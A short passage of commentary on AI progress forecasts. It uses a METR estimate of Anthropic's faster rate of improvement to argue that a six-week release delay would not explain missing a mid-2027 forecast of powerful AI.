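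So far, holding back is a poor excuse for missing the near dates. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before. A year at that pace brings about two years of progress at the old one, a gain of roughly a year. A six-week delay at the doubled pace gives up only about three months of progress at the old rate, so Anthropic is still much further along than its earlier trend would have taken it. If powerful AI still doesn't exist in mid-2027, the likelier explanation is that the forecast required even faster progress than this.
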